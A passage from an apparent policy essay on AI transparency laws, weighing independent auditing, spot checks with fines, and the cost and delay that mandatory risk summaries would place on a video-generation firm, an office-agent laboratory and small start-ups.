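Companies may also change their behavior before anyone reads a summary. If the video firm finds a week before launch that its filter misses 10% of banned clips, about 2,000 a day would get through. It can fix the filter or publish that number on its website. The prospect of publication can influence this choice even if few people read the summaries, as long as an executive expects one hostile reader. This effect is very hard to measure because outsiders never see the number the firm would have published. None of the studies of New York's law or of the platform reports could rule it out.

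### Adding auditors

Bommasani and colleagues write that "transparency alone is insufficient", because tobacco companies distorted public understanding even after good evidence was available. They want independent parties to verify what companies claim. Their report deliberately leaves out AI's effects on work and many kinds of misuse, so it isn't an endorsement of summaries for media generators or office agents, but the point about verification seems to apply equally to those models.

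Americans for Responsible Innovation also criticises SB 53 for lacking verification, and points out that the law does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model already in use. Relying on embarrassment or lost customers to make companies reduce that kind of risk would be reckless. A law that only requires developers of media generators to publish risk summaries is easier to defend where another law, such as the EU's new ban on sexual deepfakes, already sets a safety standard.

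New York and the EU both required audits, but the results were disappointing. New York's auditors calculated ratios from whatever data they could get, and clients could hide the results. YouTube's auditor apparently didn't explain whether the reminders worked. Studies of pollution monitoring have found that both regulated companies and the outside auditors meant to check them reported false data.

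Brundage and colleagues have anticipated much of this. They propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an audit is worth. At the lower levels the auditor depends heavily on what the company provides, and at the highest the auditor could rule out significant deception. They recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second soon for the leading companies, and concede that the top two aren't yet feasible. They also want:

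- disclosure of financial ties between auditors and developers
- waiting periods for people who move between the two
- ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine
- a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation

Auditing is a lot to require of a mid-sized video firm, and most of its summary doesn't need it, because anyone with an account can repeat the test of its filters. An auditor is more useful for the parts outsiders can't check, such as the results with the filters off, the daily volume and whether the chief executive approved the release on the stated date. The office agent's summary needs auditing more, because the laboratory chose the reviewers and the tasks, and no single customer sees enough work to test the overall figures.

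Officials could also retest the figures in a random sample of summaries from smaller firms. If they picked one summary in ten and fined firms $1 million for a false figure, a firm that lied would face an expected fine of $100,000. That would deter a firm that could fix its filter for $50,000 but not one that needed to spend $500,000, so the fine should rise with the size of the service.

### Cost and delay

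Opponents worry most about the effect on small firms. Bommasani and colleagues also warn against burdensome requirements that give established companies an unfair advantage. Large laboratories already employ people to write system cards, but a start-up might have to take an engineer off the product to do this work.

The cost of a summary would depend mainly on how many tests it requires and how clear the questions are. Suppose the video firm spends 100 hours reviewing clips for all the listed harms and 150 hours writing prompts and organising volunteers, at $60 an hour. A lawyer works on it for 50 hours at $500 an hour, and managers for 20 hours at $250. The total is $45,000, about 0.06% of the firm's $80 million revenue.

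The same work would cost a start-up with $1 million in revenue 4.5% of that revenue, and four summaries a year would cost 18%. This is a serious objection to a law that covers everyone who passes the likeness test. The objection is weaker if the law also requires a minimum serving capacity, because few companies that small can produce millions of clips a day. A free app with investors' money and little income could still meet both conditions, and the law should cover it because it could do as much harm as a profitable app.

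The lawyer's fees make up more than half of the bill. Vague questions about "appropriate" measures would increase that share, while a form that requires a count, a date and a limit would reduce it. A common national format would also help, because the firm could answer once.

The office agent would cost more to assess. If two experienced people each spend half an hour on each of its 500 test tasks, that is 500 hours, or $50,000 at $100 an hour. This is trivial for the laboratory but a heavy expense for a ten-person company selling a bookkeeping tool. Shared tasks from a public agency and smaller tests for small firms, both suggested earlier, would reduce the cost.

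Delay could easily cost more than the tests. If a new version would raise the video firm's revenue by 10%, or $8 million a year, each day of delay would cost about $22,000 and a month about $660,000, nearly 15 times the cost of the summary. Users would also wait longer, and a rival in a country without the law could release a similar version first.

The firm can avoid most of this wait by testing early versions while its engineers are still developing the model, then repeating only the main tests on the final version. If the repeated tests took a week, the delay would cost about $150,000. Firms would be tempted to skip them and publish the earlier results, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.3-Codex when it relied on results from attacks on older models' safeguards. A law could allow this for small updates if the summary gives the version tested and the firm publishes new results within a few weeks.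 The law shouldn't allow it for downloadable weights, because the firm can't recall them.
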